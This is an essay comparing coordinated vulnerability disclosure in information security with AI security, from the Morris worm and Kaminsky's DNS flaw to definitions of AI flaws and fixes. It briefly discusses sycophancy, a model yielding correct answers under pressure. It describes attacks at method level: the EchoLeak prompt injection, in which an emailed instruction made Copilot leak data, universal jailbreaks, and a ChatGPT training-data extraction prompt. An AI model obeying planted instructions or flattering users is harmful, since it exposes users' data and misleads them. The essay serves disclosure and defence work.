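# Vulnerability disclosure and professionalisation in AI security, compared with information security

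## How information security learned to disclose vulnerabilities

Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about a security weakness in a computer system, usually starting with the organisation that can repair it and later informing the public. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. All large software has vulnerabilities, and outsiders find many of them. Those outsiders then have information that the software's maker needs and that a criminal would want.

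Over about four decades, researchers, software companies and governments worked out a routine for handling information about vulnerabilities, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). During the same period, searching for vulnerabilities went from a hobby to paid work, with job titles, conferences and certificates. People who secure AI systems are now borrowing both the routine and the ideas about who is competent to do the work, although AI systems behave quite differently from the software for which these were developed.

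### The routine, step by step

In CVD, the person who finds a weakness (the finder) reports it privately so that it can be fixed before it becomes public. The supplier, called the vendor in older texts, makes or maintains the product. The user, or deployer, runs the product and has to install any fix. A coordinator is a third party that passes reports between finders and all the affected suppliers. The oldest coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, a cloud company both writes and runs its software.

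Suppose a researcher discovers that a malformed file lets her run her own commands on a company's file server. She does only what is needed to confirm the problem, then looks for the company's vulnerability disclosure policy, the public page where a supplier states what outsiders may test and where to send reports. She sends a summary and a demonstration. American, Japanese, Dutch and British agencies give suppliers joint advice on handling such reports in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They advise suppliers to acknowledge a report within a stated time, such as two or three business days, and to keep reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook or accidentally disclose them.

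The supplier's staff then try to reproduce the failure and decide how urgent it is. Reporters sometimes overestimate the impact and sometimes underestimate it, and Householder and colleagues warn that an adversary may file a report just to see how the supplier reacts. If the weakness is real, the supplier or another authorised body assigns it a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public catalogue number that customers, scanning tools and rival suppliers can all use to identify the same weakness.

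Developers meanwhile prepare a patch, which removes the weakness, or a mitigation, which makes it harder to exploit or less harmful. It is good practice for them to let the finder test the fix or mitigation, and to search the rest of the product for the same kind of mistake. Everyone who knows about the weakness keeps it from the public until an agreed publication date, a restriction called an embargo. On that date the supplier issues an advisory that gives the affected versions, root cause, severity, any known attacks and the remedy, and normally credits the finder.

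At this point nobody is safer, because users still have to install the fix. Householder and colleagues point out that a doctor's desktop computer might get its patch long before the MRI scanner that produces her data. Some suppliers include the fix in a routine update without publishing an advisory. CISA and its partners discourage these silent fixes, arguing that customers are far less likely to install an update if they don't know why it matters.

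Disclosure can go wrong if the vendor never responds, if someone leaks the details, or if a second person finds the same vulnerability and has no obligation to keep it secret. Coordinators help most when a case involves many vendors, when the finder is inexperienced, or when the finder and vendor are in dispute.

### From the Morris worm to the 45-day rule

On 2 November 1988, a self-copying program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, spread across the early internet. It hit about 6,000 computers, according to Claims Journal (2015). An informal network of internet users dealt with it, as the National Academies' *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams* records. Six days later, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires of the US defence research agency DARPA wrote a confidential memo proposing a more permanent "National Computer Infection Action Team" with staff on call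 around the clock, according to Communications of the ACM. By 14 November, DARPA and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute had agreed to start the team as the Computer Emergency Response Team.

The team's main job was to respond to the next worm, but DARPA (1988) also wanted it to be a focal point for identifying and repairing vulnerabilities. DARPA's reasoning, which is still the argument for having a coordinator, was that the machines on the network were too varied for any single organisation to employ all the necessary experts.

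According to IT World Canada's *U.S. centre steps up disclosure of security holes*, CERT issued advisories only for problems it thought particularly serious. The advisories gave little technical detail, and many administrators found them useless. On 5 November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could post a vulnerability in full. *From subversives to CEOs*, by Goerzen and Coleman, recounts that the first archived post discussed a recent CERT advisory, and the first reply thanked the poster for leaving out the "legal noise". Chasin began moderating the list in June 1995, mainly to reduce chatter. The list had about 2,500 subscribers by then and more than 40,000 by early 2000.

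Bugtraq became the home of the full-disclosure movement, whose members held that users are better off knowing everything about a vulnerability, whether or not a patch exists. Rauch (1999) made the case in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, though he was not neutral, having co-founded SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq by then. He argued that attackers often had a working exploit months or years before the supplier heard of the flaw, contrary to the assumption behind private reporting that the honest finder was first. In a number of cases, exploits also surfaced between the private report and the patch, either because of a leak or because somebody else had found the same flaw. In both situations, administrators who have not been told are exposed without knowing it, so they cannot even test the network, apply a workaround or keep watch.

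The critics replied that overworked administrators could not keep up with public exploits, and that suppliers and response teams should fix problems while releasing as little information as possible. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a more extreme movement that wanted to stop all publication of unknown exploits, to keep tools from unskilled attackers. Rauch himself conceded that publication gives dangerous code to careless people, but pointed out that full disclosure still allowed people to tell the supplier first, which Bugtraq encouraged.

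Rauch's evidence was thin. It rested mainly on one case, chosen by an advocate, in which somebody published an exploit for a hole in Microsoft's IIS web server and relatively few of the millions of vulnerable machines were attacked. He also claimed that open discussion had cut new exploits of one common programming error, the buffer overrun, from ten a week to a trickle, but the Code Red worm of 2001 and the Slammer worm of 2003 both relied on buffer overruns. The point that attackers can find vulnerabilities independently has held up much better. CISA and its partners make it in 2026, when they caution that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk.

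Publicity did seem to make suppliers take security more seriously, though most of the testimony again comes from one side. The hackers whom Goerzen and Coleman interviewed remembered Microsoft stonewalling them through the 1990s. In March 1997 a free-software developer, Jeremy Allison, released a tool that let anyone with administrator access extract scrambled passwords from Windows NT, and Microsoft denied that this revealed a security flaw. By 2002, after years of public embarrassment, Bill Gates had declared security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft went on to hire some of its critics. Other pressures were at work in those years, so it is hard to tell how much Bugtraq contributed, but a supplier that expects its bugs to be made public has an obvious reason to fix them.

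In the same period, suppliers, researchers and databases each used their own names for a weakness, so readers could not tell whether two warnings described the same one. In 1999 MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, began publishing the CVE list, which gives each vulnerability a single number. Standard product names, a catalogue of weakness types and the CVSS severity score followed in the mid-2000s, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024).

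In 2000 the two sides moved towards each other. A hacker who called himself Rain Forest Puppy published RFPolicy, a short text that finders could attach to a report. It gave the supplier five working days to reply, and the finder would delay publication while the supplier worked on a fix, as long as the supplier stayed in touch. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, told Bugtraq readers that from 9 October CERT/CC would now publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC could change the date because of active exploitation, an especially serious or trivial threat, or a need to change an established standard. It still declined to publish exploit code. Lemos (2000), in *CERT to disclose software flaws*, thought the announcement might end a fight of more than a decade. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still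 sets a 45-day period.

### Deadlines, standards and bounties

Suppliers called the conduct they wanted from finders "responsible disclosure". Finders disliked the term because it made their behaviour a moral question, but not the supplier's. In this usage, "irresponsible" described a researcher who published after a year of unanswered emails, but not the company that had ignored them. In 2010 Microsoft proposed the word "coordinated" instead, and others adopted it, probably because it describes a procedure without blaming anyone.

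Deadlines also became firmer. In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for serious weaknesses in other companies' products as well as Google's own. It gave suppliers 90 days from the report, then published the weakness whether or not they had fixed it. Several large companies complained when their time ran out. Unlike a lone researcher, the team had an employer that was hard to deter with legal threats.

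By then the routine was becoming an international standard. ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014 and revised in 2018, covers how suppliers deal with outsiders, including receiving reports and issuing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers how suppliers handle a report internally between those two steps, and CERT/CC adapts its list of phases from the 2019 edition. Governments have since made parts of this compulsory. US federal civilian agencies must publish disclosure policies, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act extends the requirement to suppliers of digital products.

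Organisations also began paying outsiders to report weaknesses within a stated scope, through programmes called bug bounties. Netscape ran an early one in 1995 for its web browser, and large companies took up the idea in earnest around 2010. HackerOne, a firm that runs such programmes for other companies, opened in 2012. By March 2016 it had brokered fixes for more than 19,100 bugs and payments of more than $6.4 million, according to the careers site Vault. If those figures are right, the average was roughly $335 a bug, which is little for a specialist, though an average can hide a few large payments.

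Together, these practices amount to a bargain. The finder keeps the weakness secret for a limited time, the supplier uses that time to produce a fix, and then the public is told. Both sides had reasons beyond goodwill to accept it. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* reminds federal agencies that anyone who holds information about a vulnerability can publish it at any time without warning. A supplier that wants time therefore has to make waiting attractive by replying promptly, giving credit and promising not to sue. The finder gets a safer outcome for users and possibly a reputation or payment. Without a deadline, the supplier could accept the secrecy and never deliver the fix.

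The bargain also depends on facts about ordinary software that rarely had to be spelled out: someone can fix the weakness, the fix lasts and reaches most users, and the weakness can be kept secret for a few weeks or months.

### Dan Kaminsky's DNS flaw

The best-known test of the bargain came in 2008 and involved the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as a bank's web address into the numeric addresses computers use. Servers look up these numeric addresses and store them in a cache. An attacker who can put a forged address in a server's cache can send everyone who relies on that server to the attacker's machine instead of the bank's.

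The main protection against forged replies was a 16-bit identifier in each question, with 65,536 possible values. The server accepted only a reply with the same identifier, so a forger needed 32,768 guesses on average, as CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) explains. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, found a way to combine known weaknesses to make the guessing fast and reliable. Because the problem was partly in the protocol itself, it affected most DNS software, whoever had written it.

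Any supplier that patched first would have endangered the customers of all the others, so Kaminsky and CERT/CC told the suppliers privately and aimed for a common release date. According to CERT/CC's records, Hewlett-Packard, Fujitsu and several others were notified on 21 April 2008, Cisco on 1 May, and Apple and the Debian Linux project on 5 May. Gentoo, another Linux project, was not notified until 6 June. On 8 July, 78 days after the first notices, many suppliers released updates together and CERT/CC published its note. The wait was much longer than CERT/CC's usual 45 days, but its 2000 policy allowed exceptions for problems in a standard.

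The suppliers' updates were mostly a mitigation. US-CERT reported that the suppliers had agreed to send each DNS query from a randomly chosen port, so that a forger has to guess the port as well as the identifier. This adds up to about 16 bits, which raises the number of combinations from 65,536 to as many as about four billion. Funkwerk, a maker of network equipment, told its customers that the update had removed their susceptibility. CERT/CC wrote more cautiously that, without changes to the protocol, such measures can make the attack impractical but cannot completely prevent it. Some routers rewrite port numbers in predictable ways, so a user could install the update and still lose much of its benefit. Force10 Networks had told CERT/CC before publication that its products were unaffected, but later had to retract this.

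The numbering also caused some confusion. Microsoft and Cisco both used CVE-2008-1447, but Microsoft also listed a second number, CVE-2008-1454. On the day of the announcement, a poster using the name security curmudgeon (2008), in *Major DNS vulnerability announced [CVE Question]* asked whether the CVE list would keep those two numbers for the underlying issues and add the affected suppliers to them.

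Kaminsky withheld the details to give users about four weeks to install the updates. He planned to present the details in early August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Experts therefore had to take the danger on trust, and several wouldn't. *CERT VU#800113 Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (Gilmore, 2008) is part of a discussion in which Lutz Donnerhacke called the announcement a very weak claim and asked what was new in it. Bellovin (2008) noted in *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* that Paul Vixie had described the basic idea in 1995, in a section titled "What We Cannot Fix".

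The secret lasted about two weeks after the updates were released. By 23 July JVN (2008), Japan's vulnerability database, was relaying news that the blog of Matasano, a security firm, had inadvertently revealed much of it. Users who had not yet installed the update lost the rest of their head start on attackers. Still, the embargo had held for eleven weeks among competing companies and volunteer projects on three continents, and it broke only once the updates were available. Part of the reason is surely that the updates showed everybody that the remedy was to randomise ports, so skilled people knew where to look for the flaw.

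### What is different about an AI system

Kaminsky's flaw was unusual for software in that many suppliers shared it and the fix only made attacks less likely to succeed. Shared flaws and partial fixes are common in AI systems because of how developers build them.

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mainly of billions of numbers called weights. Programmers write the code that trains and runs the model, but the training process sets the weights, adjusting them until the model predicts text well and then further until it behaves more or less as its developer wants. If a file server runs a stranger's commands, an engineer can usually find and change the faulty lines of code, but a model that gives dangerous advice has no such lines to fix. Cattell and colleagues list the remedies as retraining the model, modifying its architecture or redefining its purpose,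 all of which are slower and less certain than editing code.

A model can also answer the same question safely one time and unsafely the next. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software around it typically picks one at random according to those probabilities. If an attack works one time in a hundred, for example, someone who tries it twenty times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it work, and may conclude in good faith that the report was wrong. Some errors are also expected. In Cattell and colleagues' example of a spam filter, the supplier learns almost nothing from one missed email, but an easy way to get past the filter is worth reporting.

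People use AI models through products built around them. The developer adds standing instructions, filters that check inputs and outputs, and often tools that let the model search the web, send email or run code. A weakness may be in any of these layers or in how they fit together. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's model Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and reaches people through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. If a report names only "Claude", the developer has to guess which version, mode and product it concerns.

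Where a model runs also affects how its problems can be fixed. A hosted model runs on its supplier's servers, so the supplier can quickly change it for everyone without users installing anything. Users often cannot tell that the model has changed, and a finder may be unable to reproduce a problem from the week before. An open-weight model can be downloaded by anyone. Its developer can release a better version but cannot recall existing copies, and people who hold a copy can retrain it to behave differently.

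Developers use safeguards to try to stop models from giving harmful help. These include training the model to refuse and running separate filters alongside it. A jailbreak is an input or method that bypasses these safeguards, so that the model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request.

In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows the text as if it were an instruction. The victim is typically the user, who may have asked only for a summary of the page.

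## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI system

A supplier that receives a report must first decide whether it describes a vulnerability. The answer is obvious for a file server that runs a stranger's commands, but for an AI system this is often the hardest step. If the supplier decides that it does, it will normally start work on a fix and ask the finder not to publish the details in the meantime. If it decides that the model merely made a mistake, it may do neither.

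### Vulnerability, flaw, hazard and incident

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as anything that lets someone break a security policy, whether it comes from a programming error, a configuration choice, a design decision or an unexpected interaction between two systems. The CVE programme's narrower definition, which Cattell and colleagues quote, requires a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, that is, to read protected data, alter it or put a service out of action. A user who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison has done none of these, so the case falls outside the CVE definition but could still meet CERT/CC's.

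Longpre and colleagues define a flaw more broadly than a vulnerability. They keep CERT/CC's wording but extend it to cover policies on safety and other undesirable effects as well as security. A flaw needs no attacker, and it need not have hurt anyone yet. Their glossary defines hazard and vulnerability in the same words, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. It distinguishes the terms only by who uses them, with safety engineers talking of hazards and security professionals of vulnerabilities. In practice the two groups tend to imagine different causes. An engineer checking a car's brakes thinks about wear and wet roads, while a security specialist thinks about tampering.

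An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred. CERT/CC also counts attempted violations, so it would count an attack that a filter stops as an incident, but Longpre and colleagues would not.

Suppose a company's AI assistant answers questions from the staff email archive, and text planted in an email could make it reveal salaries. The assistant has a vulnerability, which is also a flaw and a hazard. If somebody plants the text and the salaries leak, there is also an incident. If nobody interferes, but the assistant invents a salary and a manager acts on it, a flaw has caused an incident without any vulnerability. CERT/CC also separates a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance of it. If another company ran the same assistant without connecting it to anything confidential, its copy would have no salaries to reveal.

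### Four kinds of weakness

AI products contain a lot of conventional software, which has conventional bugs. The CVE list has entries for NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch, code libraries that developers use to build models. The established disclosure process works for these bugs with little change.

Prompt injection is a weakness of a product more than of a model, because the damage depends on what the product lets the model access. Cattell and colleagues point out that a basic chatbot might not be vulnerable, whereas a system with access to someone's email or calendar needs proper disclosure. When they wrote in 2024, Microsoft's bounty programme excluded prompt injections unless they exposed other users' privileged information. The injections it did cover look a lot like an ordinary security problem, in which an outsider gains access to a user's data.

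In a jailbreak, the attacker is a user who gets around the supplier's rules about what the model may help with, without breaking into an account or stealing a file. Any victim is probably someone else who has never used the product. Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability therefore depends largely on whether the supplier's rules count as a security policy.

Harmful behaviour can also occur without an attacker. In one of Cattell and colleagues' examples, a supplier claims that its model is free of demographic bias, and an independent auditor agrees. Someone later discovers bias against a group that the auditor never examined. Members of that group need to know, and the supplier deserves a chance to correct the model. Coordinated disclosure serves both of these needs.

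### Judging a model without a specification

Calling something a bug implies that the software should have done something else. For ordinary programs, a written specification or common sense determines the correct behaviour. According to Cattell and colleagues, a learned model, which its developer expects to make some mistakes, has no equivalent standard. They add that a model often has no distinct "exploited" state that an investigator could check for. Some outputs are unacceptable even once, while others matter only as a pattern across a very large number of cases, and somebody has to decide where each report falls between those extremes.

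Facebook's content moderation, which combines several models, human reviewers and a complicated set of rules, illustrates how hard it can be to distinguish a vulnerability from ordinary error. A critic could collect a damning set of wrong decisions from a system that works about as well as anyone could expect, and people would lose trust in it. Facebook could also dismiss a valid complaint by claiming that the errors were within normal limits. No outsider could check that claim, so a real problem would remain.

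Cattell and colleagues propose Coordinated Flaw Disclosure (CFD), in which the supplier publishes the missing specification in an extended model card. An ordinary model card describes a model and its intended uses. The extended card would cover the whole system, including any filters around the model, and would state the system's intent and scope. The intent consists of a mission statement and as many precise measures as possible. The scope mainly lists known problems that the supplier cannot or will not fix within the next year. A flaw is then any unexpected behaviour outside the stated intent and scope.

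One sample card, for a program that detects malicious files, lists a promised false negative rate of 0.1 for each larger customer, meaning that the program may miss one malicious file in ten. If a customer reports 50 missed files out of 500 malicious files received, the program has performed exactly at the promised rate. But if the customer tested 100 randomly chosen malicious files and the program missed 25, the true rate is clearly higher than promised, since chance would rarely produce many more than 16 misses at a rate of 0.1. A customer's report therefore needs to include the number of malicious files tried as well as the number missed.

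The same output can also be reportable in one system but not in another, depending on each system's card. A language model's card might list hate speech as a possible output. If the supplier then adds a filter, and the card for the combined system states that the filter blocks hate speech, any hate speech that gets through is a flaw.

People use general-purpose models in many ways that their developers never listed, so the scope of reportable flaws has to be able to grow. Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause, under which a regular review adds a use to the model card once it passes some threshold, such as a share of users or a number of deployments. People can then report flaws in that use. For example, if enough people asked a chatbot about their medication, bad answers would become reportable even if the developer had never advertised it for that purpose.

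A CFD report contains sample inputs, the outputs the system should not have produced, and an argument that they violate the card. The supplier checks the samples and decides whether the behaviour is a violation. It can reject the report on statistical grounds, for instance because the finder picked only the failures. The finder can appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators, who may examine the supplier's confidential data without passing it on. In ordinary disclosure, a finder whose report is rejected can only publish it and argue the case in public, which works poorly when the supplier holds the data needed to settle the dispute.

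The last part of CFD is automated verification. Software reruns the samples to confirm that the problem exists, then repeats the test on later versions, because retraining can bring an old problem back. Cattell and colleagues planned to try the whole scheme in 2024 at DEF CON 32, a hacker convention, with model cards, statistically valid reports, suppliers' responses and an adjudication panel.

A weakness of CFD is that suppliers write the standard by which others judge them. Meta published an extensive model card for Llama 2, but Mistral's card for a base model, intended as a component of other systems, was so sparse that Cattell and colleagues considered it incomplete for this process. Suppliers have a reason to promise little in their cards, because doing so leaves fewer commitments they can violate. The common-use clause limits this, and the panel can recommend publishing a harmful problem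 that lies outside the card, but both safeguards rely on suppliers choosing to take part.

### Transluce's narrower test

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (August 2026), Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reserves the term "security vulnerability" for reproducible weaknesses that meet three conditions. The weakness must be clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. Malicious actors must be able to exploit it in a way that gives them meaningful help and could reasonably lead to concrete harm in the near term. Finally, a specific, feasible technical fix must exist.

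Traditional security holes generally qualify, as do the most severe safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks or those that unlock dangerous biological or cyber capabilities. The policy describes these as a small minority of safeguard weaknesses. Most of the other problems that Transluce finds in models are "behavioural flaws", such as manipulation, deception and hate speech.

Transluce will generally tell the developer about a security vulnerability before the public. For a behavioural flaw, it decides case by case, considering whether the developer is likely to fix the problem in time and whether publicity would help customers choose safer products without helping attackers. This is sensible because some behavioural flaws, such as a chatbot flattering people into bad decisions, give attackers nothing to use, and keeping them secret leaves users uninformed.

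The requirement of wide agreement is more awkward because people often agree that something is a security problem only after somebody has publicised it, although the requirement does keep political quarrels out of a process that relies on secrecy. In 1997, for example, Microsoft denied that the Windows NT password tool revealed a flaw. A new kind of AI weakness could fail this requirement only because few people have thought about it yet.

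### Does a vulnerability have to be fixable?

Conventional security has never required a flaw to be fixable to count as a vulnerability. Checkm8 is a public exploit that attacks the first code an Apple device's processor runs at startup. It affects devices with A5 through A11 chips, including the iPhone 4S. Apple put that code in read-only memory, so no firmware update can patch it. CERT/CC still published a vulnerability note, and NIST, the US standards institute, lists the weakness in its National Vulnerability Database. The warning is useful even without a patch. The attack requires physical access, so an owner with sensitive data can guard the phone more closely or replace it.

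If fixability were part of the definition, a weakness could become a vulnerability because someone had invented a defence, even though the affected system had not changed. Developers would also have reasons to argue about whether a fix is feasible. Under Transluce's policy, a developer would want to say that it is, because that makes early warning more likely. A developer deciding whether to pay for a report might prefer to say that it is not.

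Some bounty rules already consider whether a flaw can be fixed. OpenAI (2026) says that its public safety bounty may consider flaws outside the listed categories if they create a direct path to user harm and come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Its rules exclude reports of disallowed content as "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes", according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The exclusion is a reasonable limit on what a bounty team handles, but being hard to prevent doesn't make the content less harmful.

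Fixability makes more sense as a condition for early private notice than as part of the definition of a vulnerability. A developer that cannot use the extra time gains little from it, and users lose by not knowing. Secrecy can still be justified if the information would mainly help malicious actors. Transluce has a separate exception for such information and says it applies especially to open-weight models and other systems that nobody could feasibly patch. A weakness with no fix could therefore fall outside Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability, yet need more secrecy than one that meets it.

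### Four test cases

The definitions agree easily about some weaknesses and come apart on others.

| Case | Security-policy definition | CFD | Transluce's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Vulnerability | Flaw, if the card promises to protect users' data | Security vulnerability |
| Universal jailbreak | Vulnerability, if rules on harmful help count as security policy | Flaw, if the card claims effective safeguards | Security vulnerability |
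| Sycophancy | Usually not a vulnerability | Flaw, if the card sets a standard for it | Behavioural flaw |
| Image classifier fooled by altered inputs | Vulnerability | Depends on the card | Probably fails on fixability |

Researchers at Aim Security gave the name EchoLeak to a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on an employee's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that an outsider only had to send the employee an email containing disguised instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email along with internal documents and follow the instructions. Its answer would then contain confidential details in a form that made the employee's software send them to the outsider, without anyone clicking anything. The researchers got past Microsoft's filter against planted instructions and all its other barriers.

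The researchers reported EchoLeak privately to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and both sides published on 11 June. GCVE's entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) records no exploitation and lists two severity scores out of 10, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database. EchoLeak was therefore a vulnerability under every definition here, but not an incident in Longpre and colleagues' sense. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked against a product in commercial use.

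EchoLeak seems to meet the fixability condition easily, but only because the vulnerability is described narrowly. The route by which the data left Copilot had a specific fix, but the model's tendency to follow instructions in an email did not. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, calls the attack an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products. He expects the same problem wherever a system combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send information out.

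Microsoft classified EchoLeak under a standard heading for injection, a family of weaknesses in which a program fails to neutralise special elements in its data. In SQL injection, an attack on databases, those elements include characters with a special meaning in the database's command language, which programmers can handle reliably. English has no such characters, and Reddy and Gujral explain that the strict checks used on structured input do not work reliably on ordinary language. Whether Microsoft fixed the vulnerability depends on whether it is defined as Copilot's ability to leak files by this route or its ability to obey a stranger's email.

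A supplier can write the missing specification for a universal jailbreak itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) asked for a single prompt that would make GPT-5 answer all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. The finder and OpenAI have little to argue about because a prompt clearly passes or fails. The threshold is still arbitrary, since a prompt that gets nine dangerous answers is also unsafe. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities even though blocking one prompt may leave a close variant working. It must either accept such partial remedies as technical fixes or be less strict about whether a problem can be fixed when the danger is great.

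Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, has no natural threshold at which it becomes unacceptable. A CFD card could set one, for example with a promise that the model will abandon a correct answer under pressure in fewer than 2% of test conversations. Without such a measure, the supplier can always reply that the model was being polite. Transluce calls sycophancy a behavioural flaw, but CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability could cover the same behaviour where it lets someone break an organisation's rules. For example, a shop might authorise a sycophantic model to issue refunds, and customers might learn that persistence gets them money they are not owed.

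Image classifiers have an older problem. Small alterations to a picture, sometimes too slight for a person to notice, can make a classifier mislabel it. CERT/CC treats this as a vulnerability in the algorithm. In a note on models trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors, it warns that an adversary who can interact with such a model can always fool it. If that is right, Transluce's third condition is not met, however harmful the attack. Partial defences exist, so a supplier might dispute this for a particular product.

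Cattell and colleagues give a sample scope statement that lists such alterations as a known vulnerability of an image model and warns users not to rely on the model for sensitive work. Under their scheme, listing the weakness means that finders can no longer report it. It would become reportable again if the supplier added a component to clean up altered pictures and claimed that the whole system could resist them. This exclusion matters little for an application that only sorts the user's own holiday photographs, but it matters a great deal if the classifier decides what a security camera reports.

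Existing institutions have not treated learned classifiers consistently. Cattell and colleagues describe a weakness in the security company Proofpoint's system that allowed outsiders to build a copy of its model. That weakness received a CVE identifier. Another team found a way to bypass Cylance's malware detector. CERT/CC published a vulnerability note about the bypass, but it never received a CVE identifier.

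### When an attack works only sometimes

OpenAI's safety bounty covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions such as browsing or sending messages. The hijacking must work at least 50% of the time. An attack with a much lower success rate is still likely to work if the attacker can repeat it enough times. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.05, the probability that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.95^50, or about 0.08, so the chance of at least one success is about 92%.

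That figure depends on the attempts being independent. If the supplier notices and blocks the attacker after ten attempts, the chance of a success falls to about 40%. The 5% might also mean that the attack always works on one configuration in twenty and never on the rest, in which case repeating it against the same victim achieves nothing. However, a prompt injection on a popular web page can reach many victims without being repeated against any of them. If 10,000 agents read the page, a 5% success rate means about 500 hijacked agents.

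OpenAI's 50% threshold applies to agent hijacking, and its public programme excludes jailbreaks. The Effective Altruism Forum post calls the threshold far too high because a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak. The rule doesn't cover that example, but an attack that rarely succeeds can still do serious harm. The post also quotes a more flexible rule from the programme, which accepts high-impact probabilistic exploits if the researcher can show that the result was not "a one-off fluke".

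OpenAI still has practical reasons to want a high success rate. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes the company as saying that the programme rewards bug fixes and cannot reward requests for general product improvements. Models sometimes produce bad outputs by chance, so a finder who tries hundreds of prompts will get some. If an attack works half the time, a member of staff who tries it five times has about a 97% chance of seeing it work. If it works 5% of the time, they need 59 attempts for a 95% chance, which is a lot of work for each report in a long queue.

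Checking the repair takes just as much work. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, there is about a 36% chance that 20 attempts will all fail even if the developer's change did nothing. For an attack that succeeds half the time, five failures in a row would already be good evidence that something had changed.

There are arguments for demanding better evidence from finders, but a high success rate is only one form of it. A finder could run a task 100 times with planted text meant to hijack the system and 100 times without it, and report six hijackings in the first set and none in the second. If the planted text made no difference, all six would land in the first set only about 1.4% of the time. The developer would have good evidence of a real weakness, even though the attack's success rate is far below one half.

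## What counts as a fix

In coordinated disclosure, a supplier that accepts a report is expected to use the embargo to produce a fix. For ordinary software the fix is usually a patch, but suppliers can seldom remove a weakness from a model, so most fixes for models are mitigations. A mitigation can still justify an embargo, as it did for Kaminsky's DNS flaw, but its value depends on how much protection it provides and what users lose in exchange.

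### Four remedies and their costs

A supplier can retrain the model, add or adjust a filter, restrict a tool or interface, or withdraw the model.

Retraining is the only fix that changes the model itself. Further training on examples of better behaviour is cheaper than training from scratch, but it may only hide what the model learned earlier. Removing something from the training data means repeating the original training, which is very expensive. Either kind of retraining can change any of the model's answers, so the developer has to test the whole model again.

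A filter is quicker to change because it sits outside the model. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) points out that a filter on inputs adds little delay and lets users see the answer as the model writes it. A filter on outputs can check what the model produced, but users must either wait for the check or risk seeing harmful text before the filter acts. Both kinds block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. An error rate of 0.1% on harmless requests would block 1,000 in every million, and attackers can keep rewording their requests until one gets through.

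Restricting a tool or interface is the closest equivalent to an ordinary patch, since an engineer can change specific code and check the result. But it also restricts customers who were using the feature legitimately, and attackers may find another route.

Withdrawing a hosted model ends the risk from that model, but everyone loses access to it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged cyber jailbreak. A replacement model may have the same weakness if its developer trained it in a similar way.

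### Blocking an exploit: ChatGPT's memorised text

Language models memorise parts of their training text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that outsiders could recover some of this text from ChatGPT. When asked to repeat a single word forever, its model, gpt-3.5-turbo, sometimes broke off and produced passages from its training data. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. Of the outputs they tested for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as names and email addresses.

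The team reported the attack to OpenAI and published 90 days later. Their accompanying post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, distinguishes the exploit from the vulnerability. The exploit was the request to repeat a word, which OpenAI could easily block with a filter or by training the model to refuse. The vulnerability was that the model had memorised the text and could lose its usual chatbot behaviour. The post compares blocking the exploit to a firewall that drops any web request containing one particular database command. The firewall stops that attack, but the database remains open to others.

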